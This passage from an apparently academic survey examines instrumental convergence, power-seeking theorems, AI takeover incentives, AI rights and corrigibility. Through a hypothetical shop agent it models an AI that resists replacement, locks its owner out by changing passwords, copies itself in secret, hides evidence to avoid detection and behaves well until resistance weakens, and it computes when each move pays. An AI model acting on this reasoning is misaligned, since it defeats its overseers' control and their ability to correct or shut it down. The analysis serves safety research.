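Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines meeting an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery the better choice, but he doubts he could easily have ended up with those values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes 24 arrangements of the four values, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value, but listing more crimes does not make him more likely to commit one.

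In his 2024 paper, he makes the related complaint that the theorems assume nothing about the people who design AI. He argues that the important question is how systems will turn out given the choices designers actually make. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this by presenting their result as what one should expect without other information, and by adding that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In a 2023 follow-up, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theorems to trained agents.

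Defenders can reply that the number of alternatives matters whenever training makes mistakes. Suppose developers want the shop agent to rank an orderly handover above every way of staying on, and training has a 1% chance of getting each comparison wrong. If the mistakes are independent and there are $N$ ways of staying on, the chance that the agent prefers at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

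This is about 9% for nine alternatives and 95% for 300. An agent that is better at long tasks will think of more alternatives, so in this model greater competence makes the problem worse even if training is just as accurate.

In Thorstad's example of the old lady, the mistakes would not be independent. Someone who understands why robbing her is wrong doesn't face a separate risk of approving of blackmail. If one piece of understanding covers all the alternatives, the chance of a mistake stays near 1% whether there are nine alternatives or 300. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to have learned enough about morality for this to hold, though an agent can understand a rule without caring about it. The theorems don't model how an agent acquires its values, so they can't settle the matter.

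## What can be predicted of a rational agent whose goals are unknown

Turner's theorems concern rewards attached to states. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney ask more generally what an observer can predict about an agent if all the observer knows is that the agent is rational. Both give the agent random goals and work out what it would choose. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney thinks it contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction.

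### Desires drawn at random

Gallow calls his agent Sia. A number $D(W)$ measures how well each possible history of the world, $W$, would satisfy Sia's desires. If an act $A$ would lead to history $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, its expected utility is

$$\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

and Sia picks the act with the highest total. Gallow draws the numbers at random. They all have the same average, each is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and learning one number tells an observer nothing about the others. A history includes Sia's own choices, so Sia may care about what it does as well as what comes of it.

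Some desires give no reason to gather power. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, upgrading its mind or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Gallow doesn't treat this as a refutation of Bostrom's thesis, which is about a wide range of goals rather than every goal.

His more general result is that in any single decision, random desires are as likely to favor act $A$ over act $B$ as the reverse. For example, if the shop agent had random desires and could only rent a server or not rent one, an observer should put the chance of renting at 50%. This holds however useful the server would be for making money, because the agent is as likely to dislike a history with more money in it as to like it.

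### Three biases

With three or more options, the odds can become uneven. Suppose one act leads to a single history for certain, another to either of two histories with equal probability, and another to any of four. The expected utility of the certain act is one random number, while the others are averages of two or four. Averages tend to fall near the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

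$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

which is 1 for the certain act, about 0.71 for the one with two possible histories and 0.5 for the one with four. Sia then chooses them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. This is Gallow's bias toward leaving less to chance. He doubts that it favors self-improvement, since Sia can't easily foresee what a smarter Sia would do.

He also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose the shop agent will later choose between selling toys and selling books, and a software update would make it prefer toys. If it refuses the update, it can pick whichever it now likes better. If it accepts, it will certainly sell toys. So the value of refusing is the larger of two random numbers, while the value of accepting is a single random number. If all three come from the same distribution, the agent refuses two-thirds of the time, even though it might enjoy being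 updated.

The bias toward having more choices later works in a similar way. In a game with ten prizes, Sia can each day either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is the best only one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day 90% of the time.

But an option that leads to more choices can also put an agent's survival at risk. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. After each round it survives, it gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play, other things being equal.

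All three biases are modest. Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia picks it more than $1/n$ of the time from $n$ options, so a convergent act can still be rare when $n$ is large. He compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to answer 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither answer is likely.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

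Gallow finds much support for only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rationality requires it. In a version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints that day but doesn't press the button, and the wall stays half painted. She stopped painting only after she had lost the goal, so they conclude that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

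The obvious objection is that Marian made her mistake when she didn't press the button. Southan and colleagues answer that instrumental rationality allows someone to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will have given up by the time they fail. A critic replied that people are irrational about means when they don't take a necessary means to something they want, whether or not they later fail. The critic added that when Marian decided about the button, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to keep that goal to get one.

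The critic is right about the kind of agent that worries AI safety researchers. Let $V_0$ be the agent's present way of valuing states of the world and $V_t$ the way it will value them at time $t$. An agent could try to maximize either of these sums:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

A shop agent that values profit and uses the sum on the left will refuse an update that makes it value tidy shelves, because it expects the update to reduce profit. If it used the sum on the right, it would switch to whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. One of the paper's authors said in discussion that the argument assumes neither formula and doesn't predict what an agent will do, but granted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. So even if the paper is right about what rationality requires, an agent that judges the future by its present goals will probably still protect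 them.

### Single plans and shared first steps

A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* raised a more damaging objection to his 50% result. Over a long task, an agent chooses between whole sequences of actions. Any one sequence that begins with better technology may be no more likely to be optimal than any one that doesn't, yet nearly all the optimal sequences could still begin with better technology. Bostrom's thesis is about how many optimal sequences share a step, and we can't determine that by comparing sequences two at a time.

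Gallow had already replied to an earlier version of the objection. He said that two biases have opposite effects. One favors an early step that opens up more choices, because more plans include it. The other counts against plans that seek power, because they may leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias was stronger and thought the question difficult. The commenter then proposed a test in which neither bias applies. In this test, the world is fully predictable, and the early step changes how much each choice can do but not the number of choices.

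We can apply a version of this test to the shop. The shop stocks 100 products and the agent has ten weeks. Each week it can add a product, drop one or leave the range alone. It can instead spend the first week installing software that makes each later change add or drop ten products. Without the software it can finish with any number of products from 90 to 110. With the software it can finish with any multiple of ten from 10 to 190. Suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target number of products, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 200. Installing the software is better for 170 of the 201 possible targets, worse for 18, and no different for the other 13.

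But if we apply Gallow's assumptions to the same shop, the advantage disappears, as it did when every complete year of the shop's correspondence had its own independent reward. Each of the four possible first steps leads to the same number of histories, so the agent installs the software only a quarter of the time. The two answers differ because an agent with a target of 150 products would also be fairly happy with 149, whereas we can't infer anything about Sia's opinion of 149 from its opinion of 150.

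Other commenters challenged this assumption directly, saying that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. Gallow asked what the right distribution would be. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of for someone who, like Bostrom, holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. One critic answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that developers' training methods produce, and that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The critic may well be right, but then nobody can predict much about a trained agent from its rationality alone.

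### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney asks whether any definition of power lets an observer predict choices without relying on such details. In his model, each position an agent can reach offers a set of lotteries, one for each strategy, and a larger set means more power. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities to be independent.

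One set can be larger than another in several ways. Suppose the shop can end the year selling mainly toys, books or clothes.

- **One set contains the other.** One position guarantees toys, while a second lets the agent guarantee toys or books. Nobody does worse in the second. Agents that prefer books choose it, and the rest toss a coin, so a random agent chooses it three times out of four. Tarsney's first proposition is that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose the larger set in such cases, though it may not be certain to.
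- **One set surrounds the other.** In one position, each outcome has a one-third chance whatever the agent does. In a second, it can raise any outcome it likes to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Every agent that cares at all about the result can now improve its prospects, so by his second proposition the agent is practically certain to choose the second position.
- **One set contains a renamed copy of the other.** One position guarantees toys, and a second lets the agent guarantee books or clothes. If there are no ties, a random agent chooses the second position two-thirds of the time. His third proposition promises only that it is at least as likely to choose the position with the copy.

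Tarsney gives an example where the odds in the last case are exactly even. In one position, the agent's chances of getting toys, books and clothes are fixed at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In the other, the agent can choose either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second position gives the agent more power in this sense, because swapping toys and books in the fixed lottery produces the first of these two options. Yet agents that prefer toys to books choose the first position, agents that prefer books choose the second, and both preferences are equally likely.

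The first two propositions are close to obvious, as Tarsney admits, but they imply that an agent that would be better off in a stronger position will accept some risk to get there. They don't assume that all outcomes are interchangeable, so the objection about similar worlds doesn't apply to them. They also give some support to several items on Bostrom's list. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power often enlarge the set, though Tarsney thinks the claim that they help with every goal requires a good deal of idealization.

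He defends survival in the same way. A dead agent gets only one lottery, which is over what happens without it. A living agent could probably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Gallow finds no such bias, mainly because he distinguishes outcomes more finely. In his model, being dead and being alive but idle are different histories, and Sia might prefer to be dead. Since no two acts can lead to the same history, one act's lotteries never contain another's.

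Which model fits depends on what the agent cares about. If the shop agent cares only about whether the shop makes $40,000, a year spent idle and a year switched off are the same outcome whenever the shop's results don't differ, and Tarsney's argument applies. If it also cares about doing as the owner asks, staying on against orders is a different outcome from shutting down, even if profits are equal.

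### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices are between positions that each offer some possibilities the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power always predicts which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose the shop could end up specializing in any of ten products. In one position, the agent can veto one product, and the other nine then have equal chances. In another, it can boost one product to a 25% chance, leaving each of the others with 1 in 12. Here is how two kinds of agent would judge these positions, if they value each product at either 0 or 1:

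| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one product and is happy with the rest | 1 | 11/12 |
| Likes one product and has no use for the rest | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the veto, while the one that is hard to please wants the boost. Both agents could come from distributions that meet Tarsney's assumptions, or very nearly do. An observer could still rank one position as more powerful, for example by averaging how likely each position lets the agent make each possible event. But the observer couldn't use that ranking to predict which position the agent will choose without knowing whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

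The problem is smaller when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whether the agent is easy or hard to please, no option is better for it than getting its favorite outcome for certain. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly.

It doesn't follow that every agent would try for it. Suppose success is worth almost 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and its prospects if it doesn't try are worth $v$. If $q$ is the chance of success, trying is worthwhile only when

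$$q > v$$

The shop agent that bought from the reliable supplier had a 75% chance of reaching its target, so it would try to seize near-absolute power only if its chance of succeeding were better than 75%. An agent with a 5% chance of achieving its goal by ordinary means would accept much worse odds. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about superhuman agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and relatively little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having it and trying to get it is risky.

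Even absolute power needn't reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal to later work.

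### Whether avoiding exploitation makes an agent a maximizer

Both analyses assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. A common defense of this assumption is Omohundro's argument that agents will drop preferences that expose them to sure losses, such as the preferences of the traveler who goes around in circles. Tarsney cites critical appraisals of such arguments by the philosophers Elliott Thornley (2023) and Adam Bales (2025).

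An agent can avoid some sure losses without being a maximizer. Suppose the shop agent has no preference between ending the year as a toy shop and ending it as a bookshop, and still has none when the toy shop comes with an extra $100. A maximizer can't be like this, because if two options have equal expected utility, adding a bonus to one makes the maximizer prefer it. A trader might persuade the agent to swap the toy shop with the $100 for the bookshop, and then the bookshop for the toy shop without the $100, leaving the agent $100 poorer for nothing. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. This rule blocks the second trade without requiring the agent to prefer one shop to the other.

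An agent with such gaps in its ranking may see no reason to give anything up for control over which outcome occurs. Tarsney's second proposition would then be false of that agent, because more control over toys and books is worth something only to an agent that ranks them. Developers who train an agent on profit might still produce one that ranks everything by profit, but the full ranking would then come from the training, and other competent agents could lack it.

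Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power, whatever it would bring them. Since this dislike could be arbitrarily strong, we could never be certain that an agent would choose the more powerful position. He suggests that agents might still choose power more often than not, because an observer who knows nothing about them should think an attraction to power as likely as an aversion. That assumption is reasonable for a random agent but not for the shop agent, whose developers may have spent months training it not to copy itself or lock people out.

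### More resources than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doesn't dispute that resources are useful, but asks what it means for gathering them to promote a goal. The natural answer is that it raises the probability of achieving the goal, but this leaves open what to compare it with. Comparing an action with doing nothing won't always work. If an applicant will get a job only by not pestering the hiring committee, then doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, yet it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing. Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative each time. Doing $\varphi$ rather than $\psi$ promotes goal $G$ if and only if

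$$P(G \mid \varphi) > P(G \mid \psi)$$

Bostrom's argument also needs to specify the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely face only those two options, and people could make sure of this by giving every agent a basic income. It would be dangerous if most agents had reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but for many goals the extra resources make no difference. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

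A referee suggested that most of the goals a superintelligence would actually have might require extreme resources. Sharadin answered that nobody has given a reason to think so, and that the suggestion gives up Bostrom's claim that his argument doesn't depend on knowing what the agent wants.

A stronger reply is that the probabilities are seldom exactly equal. The price of gum might have gone up, and a million dollars covers more surprises than one dollar. If a $5,000 reserve is enough for the shop agent in 99% of possible emergencies and $50,000 is enough in 99.5%, then by Sharadin's own formula the larger reserve promotes the agent's goal. But the gain is only half a percentage point, and Sharadin suspects that reasons of this kind are usually extremely weak. The agent should pursue the other $45,000 only if doing so lowers its chances of achieving its goal by less than half a point, and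 an owner who notices the missing money could easily lower them by more.

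## When seeking power provokes resistance from other agents

Most of the formal results put a single agent in a world with fixed rules. A modeler can write other people's reactions into those rules but can't derive them from the theorems. Those reactions matter a great deal in a real shop. If the agent running it changes the passwords to keep its job, the owner can call the bank, the payment company can freeze the account, and the hosting company can switch off the server. The agent may lose its budget, its supplier and the owner's trust within a day.

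The agent's power also depends partly on how much power others have. Its budget buys less advertising if a rival bids for the same space, and only one party can have the final say over the shop's account.

### When a grab for power is worth the risk

Carlsmith lists the conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over the world, and notes that the same list applies to smaller steps, such as resisting shutdown. Some conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to plan, its behavior in the case at hand must come from planning, it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include one for seizing power. Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must care about some outcome in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it, which rules out an AI whose only goal is to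 fetch coffee within five minutes.

An AI that meets all these conditions still needs an incentive, meaning that its best plan for seizing power must look better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith names five factors that decide this: how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative, how much it would value the world it ended up controlling, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure. If $p$ is the chance of success, the AI should seize power only if

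$$p\,V_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}} > V_{\text{cooperation}}$$

where the value of success already includes whatever the AI dislikes about getting there.

Suppose the agent running the shop could seize control by changing the passwords. Success has a value of 1, because an agent in full control is sure to reach $40,000, and failure has a value of 0, because the owner would close the shop. The agent could instead make an honest case for keeping its job, which we assume the owner would accept six times out of seven. The chance of reaching the target is still 0.75 under the agent and 0.4 under a replacement, so cooperating has a value of 6/7 × 0.75 + 1/7 × 0.4 = 0.7. If nobody is watching, seizing control succeeds with probability 0.9, which is above 0.7, so the agent changes the passwords. If the owner, the bank and the hosting company all respond, that probability falls to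 0.4, and the agent does better by cooperating even though its goal hasn't changed.

The agent's choice depends as much on the value of cooperating as on the resistance it would face. If the owner has already decided on the replacement, cooperating is worth only 0.4, and even full resistance no longer gives the agent a reason to hold back. The table shows the chance of success above which a grab is better than cooperating, first for an agent that values failure at 0 and then for one that wants to avoid failure as much as it wants to succeed.

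| Value of cooperating | Failure worth 0 | Failure worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 97.5% |

Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances of success fairly well, but a learned system might not. If it mistook a 40% chance for a 90% chance, it would try something that a better planner would avoid. A system trained to avoid touching passwords might never compare its options.

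### What the classic arguments assume

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, don't need most of this calculation because they assume an AI so capable that it could take over easily and in many ways. If success is nearly certain, the AI needn't worry about failure. If there are many routes, it can find one that avoids whatever it is averse to. For example, an AI trained not to lie might find a plan that involves nothing it counts as lying. And if taking over has almost no downside, even a tiny gain is reason enough. Bostrom imagined an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith points out that this plan would be much less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed.

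Without that assumption, the details of an AI's motivation start to matter. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make a paperclip. They would probably rather stay home, slightly unsure whether the paperclip was made, than leave for a month of conquest to make sure. Conquest may also damage what is being taken. A person who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom might not want one they had to bomb flat first. An AI that needs help from other AIs with different goals will probably also have to share the result with them.

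None of this helps against an AI that could take over easily, a situation Carlsmith calls extremely scary. Tarsney also found instrumental convergence more predictive in that case. But Carlsmith thinks the incentives of earlier, weaker systems matter too, because people could use those systems to improve security and alignment research before stronger ones arrive.

### Measuring power among several players

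Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended Turner's definition of power to games in which everyone chooses an action at the same time. Each player $i$ has a type $t_i$, which fixes what that player wants. If $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the other players, and $f_i$ is the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$ against them, then

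$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

A player's power is the best they could do if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over the things the player might want. Stavrianos and Turner then looked at constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total $c$. They proved that the players' powers add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

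Suppose the shop and a rival compete each week for one customer, who is worth 1. The shop wins the customer if both advertise the same product, and the rival wins if they advertise different ones. If both always advertise toys, the shop has a power of 1. The rival also has a power of 1, because it could win by switching to books. Their powers add up to 2, although only one of them can have the customer. If both choose between toys and books by tossing a coin, neither can do better than 1/2 on average, so each has a power of 1/2 and the total falls to 1.

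When opponents make no mistakes, one player can have more power only if another has less. Kokotajlo found it odd that total power is greater when everyone plays badly. Turner replied that better play leaves fewer mistakes for others to exploit.

The proof covers only players whose interests are directly opposed. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that power is not scarce in this way among players who all want the same thing. A follow-up paper, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposed that scarcity depends in general on how well the players' goals agree. For example, the shop agent and its owner both gain from a better supplier, but only one of them can win a dispute about the passwords.

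The definition also holds everyone else's strategy fixed while one agent looks for a better move, so it measures what that agent could gain before anyone reacts. Turner first considered defining power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, which would account for resistance, but decided that this wasn't quite right. In a later note on the post, he repeated his warning against treating rewards as an AI's goals.

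### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, simulated two agents with unrelated goals, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, moving around a maze with 31 cells. The human agent first learns the best way to collect reward while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best response. They repeat this with many pairs of independent, randomly drawn reward functions and calculate each agent's average power in each of the 961 combinations of positions.

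The simulations measure the correlation between the two agents' powers, not the number of conflicts. This correlation would be 1 if the same positions were good for both agents and −1 if whatever was good for one was equally bad for the other.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

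All four correlations are negative, so the agents' interests tend to clash even though their goals are unrelated. When short-sighted agents can't share a cell, each loses options by standing next to the other, so both benefit from keeping apart and the correlation becomes less negative. Far-sighted agents clash more under the same rule, because the AI gains power where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this tactic appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate passed about 0.9. In a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation between the agents' powers stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

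Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation, and there are two other reasons to be careful with it. First, every combination of positions has its own random reward, so the human's reward for standing in a particular cell changes whenever the AI moves. The agents can therefore get in each other's way even when they can walk through each other. It is as if the shop's owner enjoyed their morning coffee more or less depending on which server the agent was using. Second, the human's policy is frozen before the AI starts to learn, so the human can't resist, and the results are about what a fast learner can gain from someone who never responds.

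### Whether restraint pays among rivals

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much power is worth having when rivals respond. According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to arm themselves or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states care first about their security, and that gaining too much power can make a state less safe by uniting others against it. On this view, now known as defensive realism, a sensible state stops seeking power once it has enough to be secure.

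John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, disagreed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No state can be sure what its neighbors will want in ten years, so he thought the safest position was to be the strongest state in the region. He also thought resistance was less reliable than Waltz supposed, because threatened states often wait for another state to do the fighting. Mearsheimer counted five modern attempts to dominate a region. Napoleon's France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan failed, while the United States succeeded. He granted that one in five is not an impressive record, but took the American case as proof that a state can dominate its region.

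In terms of the decision rule, Waltz expects resistance to keep $p$ low. Mearsheimer thinks $p$ is sometimes high enough, and he values cooperation less because a peaceful neighbor may not stay peaceful. Both expect a state to seek some power, but they disagree about how much it should seek. The shop agent's cash reserve and its copy on a rented server also differ in how much power the agent seeks.

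States have no court above them, whereas the shop agent must deal with an owner, a bank and the police, so Waltz's advice fits the agent better for now. But balancing requires several parties of roughly similar strength. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. If there is only one, perhaps nobody will be strong enough to balance it, but if there are several, people may find allies among them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay expected any future war of conquest to be between coalitions that each included humans and AIs.

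### Trade as an alternative to attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using the law to make cooperation more valuable between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. Under present law, such a system is property that its owner may delete or retrain at will, and the authorities would side with the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does.

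In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem, because people would give something up by granting it and could revoke it later. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They suggest giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After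 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

They also cite evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace.

The model is more fragile than they suggest. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth only a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before it, even an endless series is worth no more than

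$$3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}$$

This is greater than 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. If an AI saw more than a 0.06% chance of the relationship ending between one trade and the next, no number of trades would be enough. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance per year, and many AI systems face a higher chance of replacement than that. Salib and Goldstein note that the game must have no fixed last round. The shop agent's job ends on December 31, so on that day it has no future trades to lose.

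Trust matters as well. Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Let $V$ be the long-run value of peaceful trade and $q$ the chance that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better choice if

$$qV > 5000q + 1000(1-q)$$

If $V$ is 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate, but if $V$ is 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and they think that granting AIs legal rights would itself signal that people intend to cooperate.

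An AI that grows rich by trading is still acquiring resources. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought this would be much better than a violent takeover and perhaps not very bad in itself. Someone else worried that AIs that owned nearly everything might legally reduce people's rights and then the human population. So legal trade, if it works, weakens an AI's reasons to seize resources violently but not its reasons to pursue wealth.

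### Waiting until resistance weakens

Resistance deters an agent only while others are strong enough to resist. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and needed nothing from them. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, since desperate people could destroy the resources it wanted. They also argue that an AI that is better than people at everything can still gain by leaving some work to them and spending its time on what it does best. But they concede this may not hold if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy.

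Salib and Goldstein's example of a war shows how the terms of peace can worsen for people as an AI grows stronger. Suppose a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and people only 8%. Both sides would still gain from a peaceful deal, but people might have to accept little more than 8%. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while the odds are even. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens.

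Deterrence also rewards concealment, because people can't resist what they don't notice. Suppose the shop's owner notices a grab with probability $d$. If its chance of success is 0.9 when nobody notices and 0.4 when somebody does, its overall chance is

$$0.9(1-d) + 0.4d = 0.9 - 0.5d$$

If cooperation is worth 0.7, the agent is deterred only when $d$ is at least 40%. Reading every log may therefore be enough to keep an owner safe, but reading a third of them may not. An agent that can hide evidence of its actions can also lower $d$ on its own.

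For the same reason, an agent that expects a much better chance of gaining power next year may do best to cooperate until then, and its good behavior would look the same as that of an agent with no interest in power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that legal rights might only delay a conflict, and that an AI could use the time to become too strong to defeat. They suggest that an AI should lose those rights if it uses its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. This rule would work only while people could detect violations and were strong enough to enforce the penalty.

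Waiting also has disadvantages. In August, the shop agent may have only weeks before its replacement arrives, so it has to act at poor odds or give up. An AI may also expect people or rival systems to grow stronger faster than it does. And waiting makes sense only for an agent that will still want something afterward. If the shop agent cares only about this year's $40,000, it has no use for power it could seize next spring.

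## Goals and constraints that take away the reason to seek more

An agent's goals may keep it from taking more power even when nobody could stop it. Bostrom expected survival and resources to help with a wide range of goals, but some goals fall outside that range, and others forbid the usual ways of gaining power. Such goals would be useful to developers only if an agent that had them could still do long tasks.

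### Caring about how the money is made

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguished preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences. An agent with only the first kind judges a plan by how the world looks once the plan is over, or long afterward. Other preferences can also concern what happens while the plan is carried out. Byrnes sketched an AI that scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips in the end and on whether "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores. He hoped to make such an AI corrigible, meaning that it would do useful work but let people correct it or shut it down.

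For the shop agent, the combined score of a plan could be

$$P(\text{target}) + w\,C$$

where $C$ is 1 if the owner stays in control and 0 if not, and $w$ is the weight the agent gives to that. The safe plan for the year had an 80% chance of success and the plan with the secret copy had 90%, so the agent declines to copy itself if $w$ is above 0.1. In August, handing over the passwords leaves a 40% chance of reaching the target, while changing them unobserved gives 90%. The agent now hands them over only if $w$ is above 0.5. An agent with a weight of 0.2 would therefore refuse the copy and later lock the owner out. An unlimited weight causes a different problem, because almost any action carries some tiny risk of breaking a rule. Carlsmith thinks the weight has to be finite, and that developers will have to strike a balance.

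Such an agent might also rewrite itself to drop the second preference. Byrnes answered that it would do this only if it planned to, and that such a plan would score very badly on human control. A commenter on his post replied that MIRI had worked on similar ideas in much more detail and failed. The commenter wanted to see the preference written as mathematics and tested in a toy world, and expected a powerful planner to find strange situations that technically count as human control. Byrnes said that nobody knows how to formalize such a concept, but that people can't formalize "going to the football game" either and still manage to plan for it. He had written the post to rebut the claim that this approach is doomed, and had since become somewhat more skeptical of the approach.

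Carlsmith prefers rules about the agent's own present actions. Suppose the shop agent wants as few false reports as possible. It might send one in August to avoid being replaced by an agent that would send five. An agent with a rule against sending false reports wouldn't send even that one. Carlsmith thinks an AI should treat instructions like this rule and check whether each action follows them, even if obeying now leads to a shutdown that keeps it from obeying later. This agent can still pursue $40,000 for a year, replanning as needed, because the owner asked it to. If the owner then asks for the passwords, it hands them over for the same reason.

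### Goals with a limit

A goal that ends on December 31 gives the agent no use for power after that date, but it doesn't protect the owner in August, when the agent still has four months to benefit from changing a password. Carlsmith notes that companies will want AIs that pursue results over several years but have little commercial reason to build ones that care about the whole future of the universe. He also expects AIs with much shorter horizons to be useful for jobs such as watching other AIs for suspicious behavior.

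A goal can also be limited in amount. If the shop has made $41,000 by early December, an agent with a target of $40,000 gains nothing from another sale. But it may see a 1% chance that refunds will bring the total below the target, which it could reduce by taking over the owner's bank account. This is the standard objection to limited goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and that it will always see a way to get what it wants "a little more reliably" by using more matter and energy.

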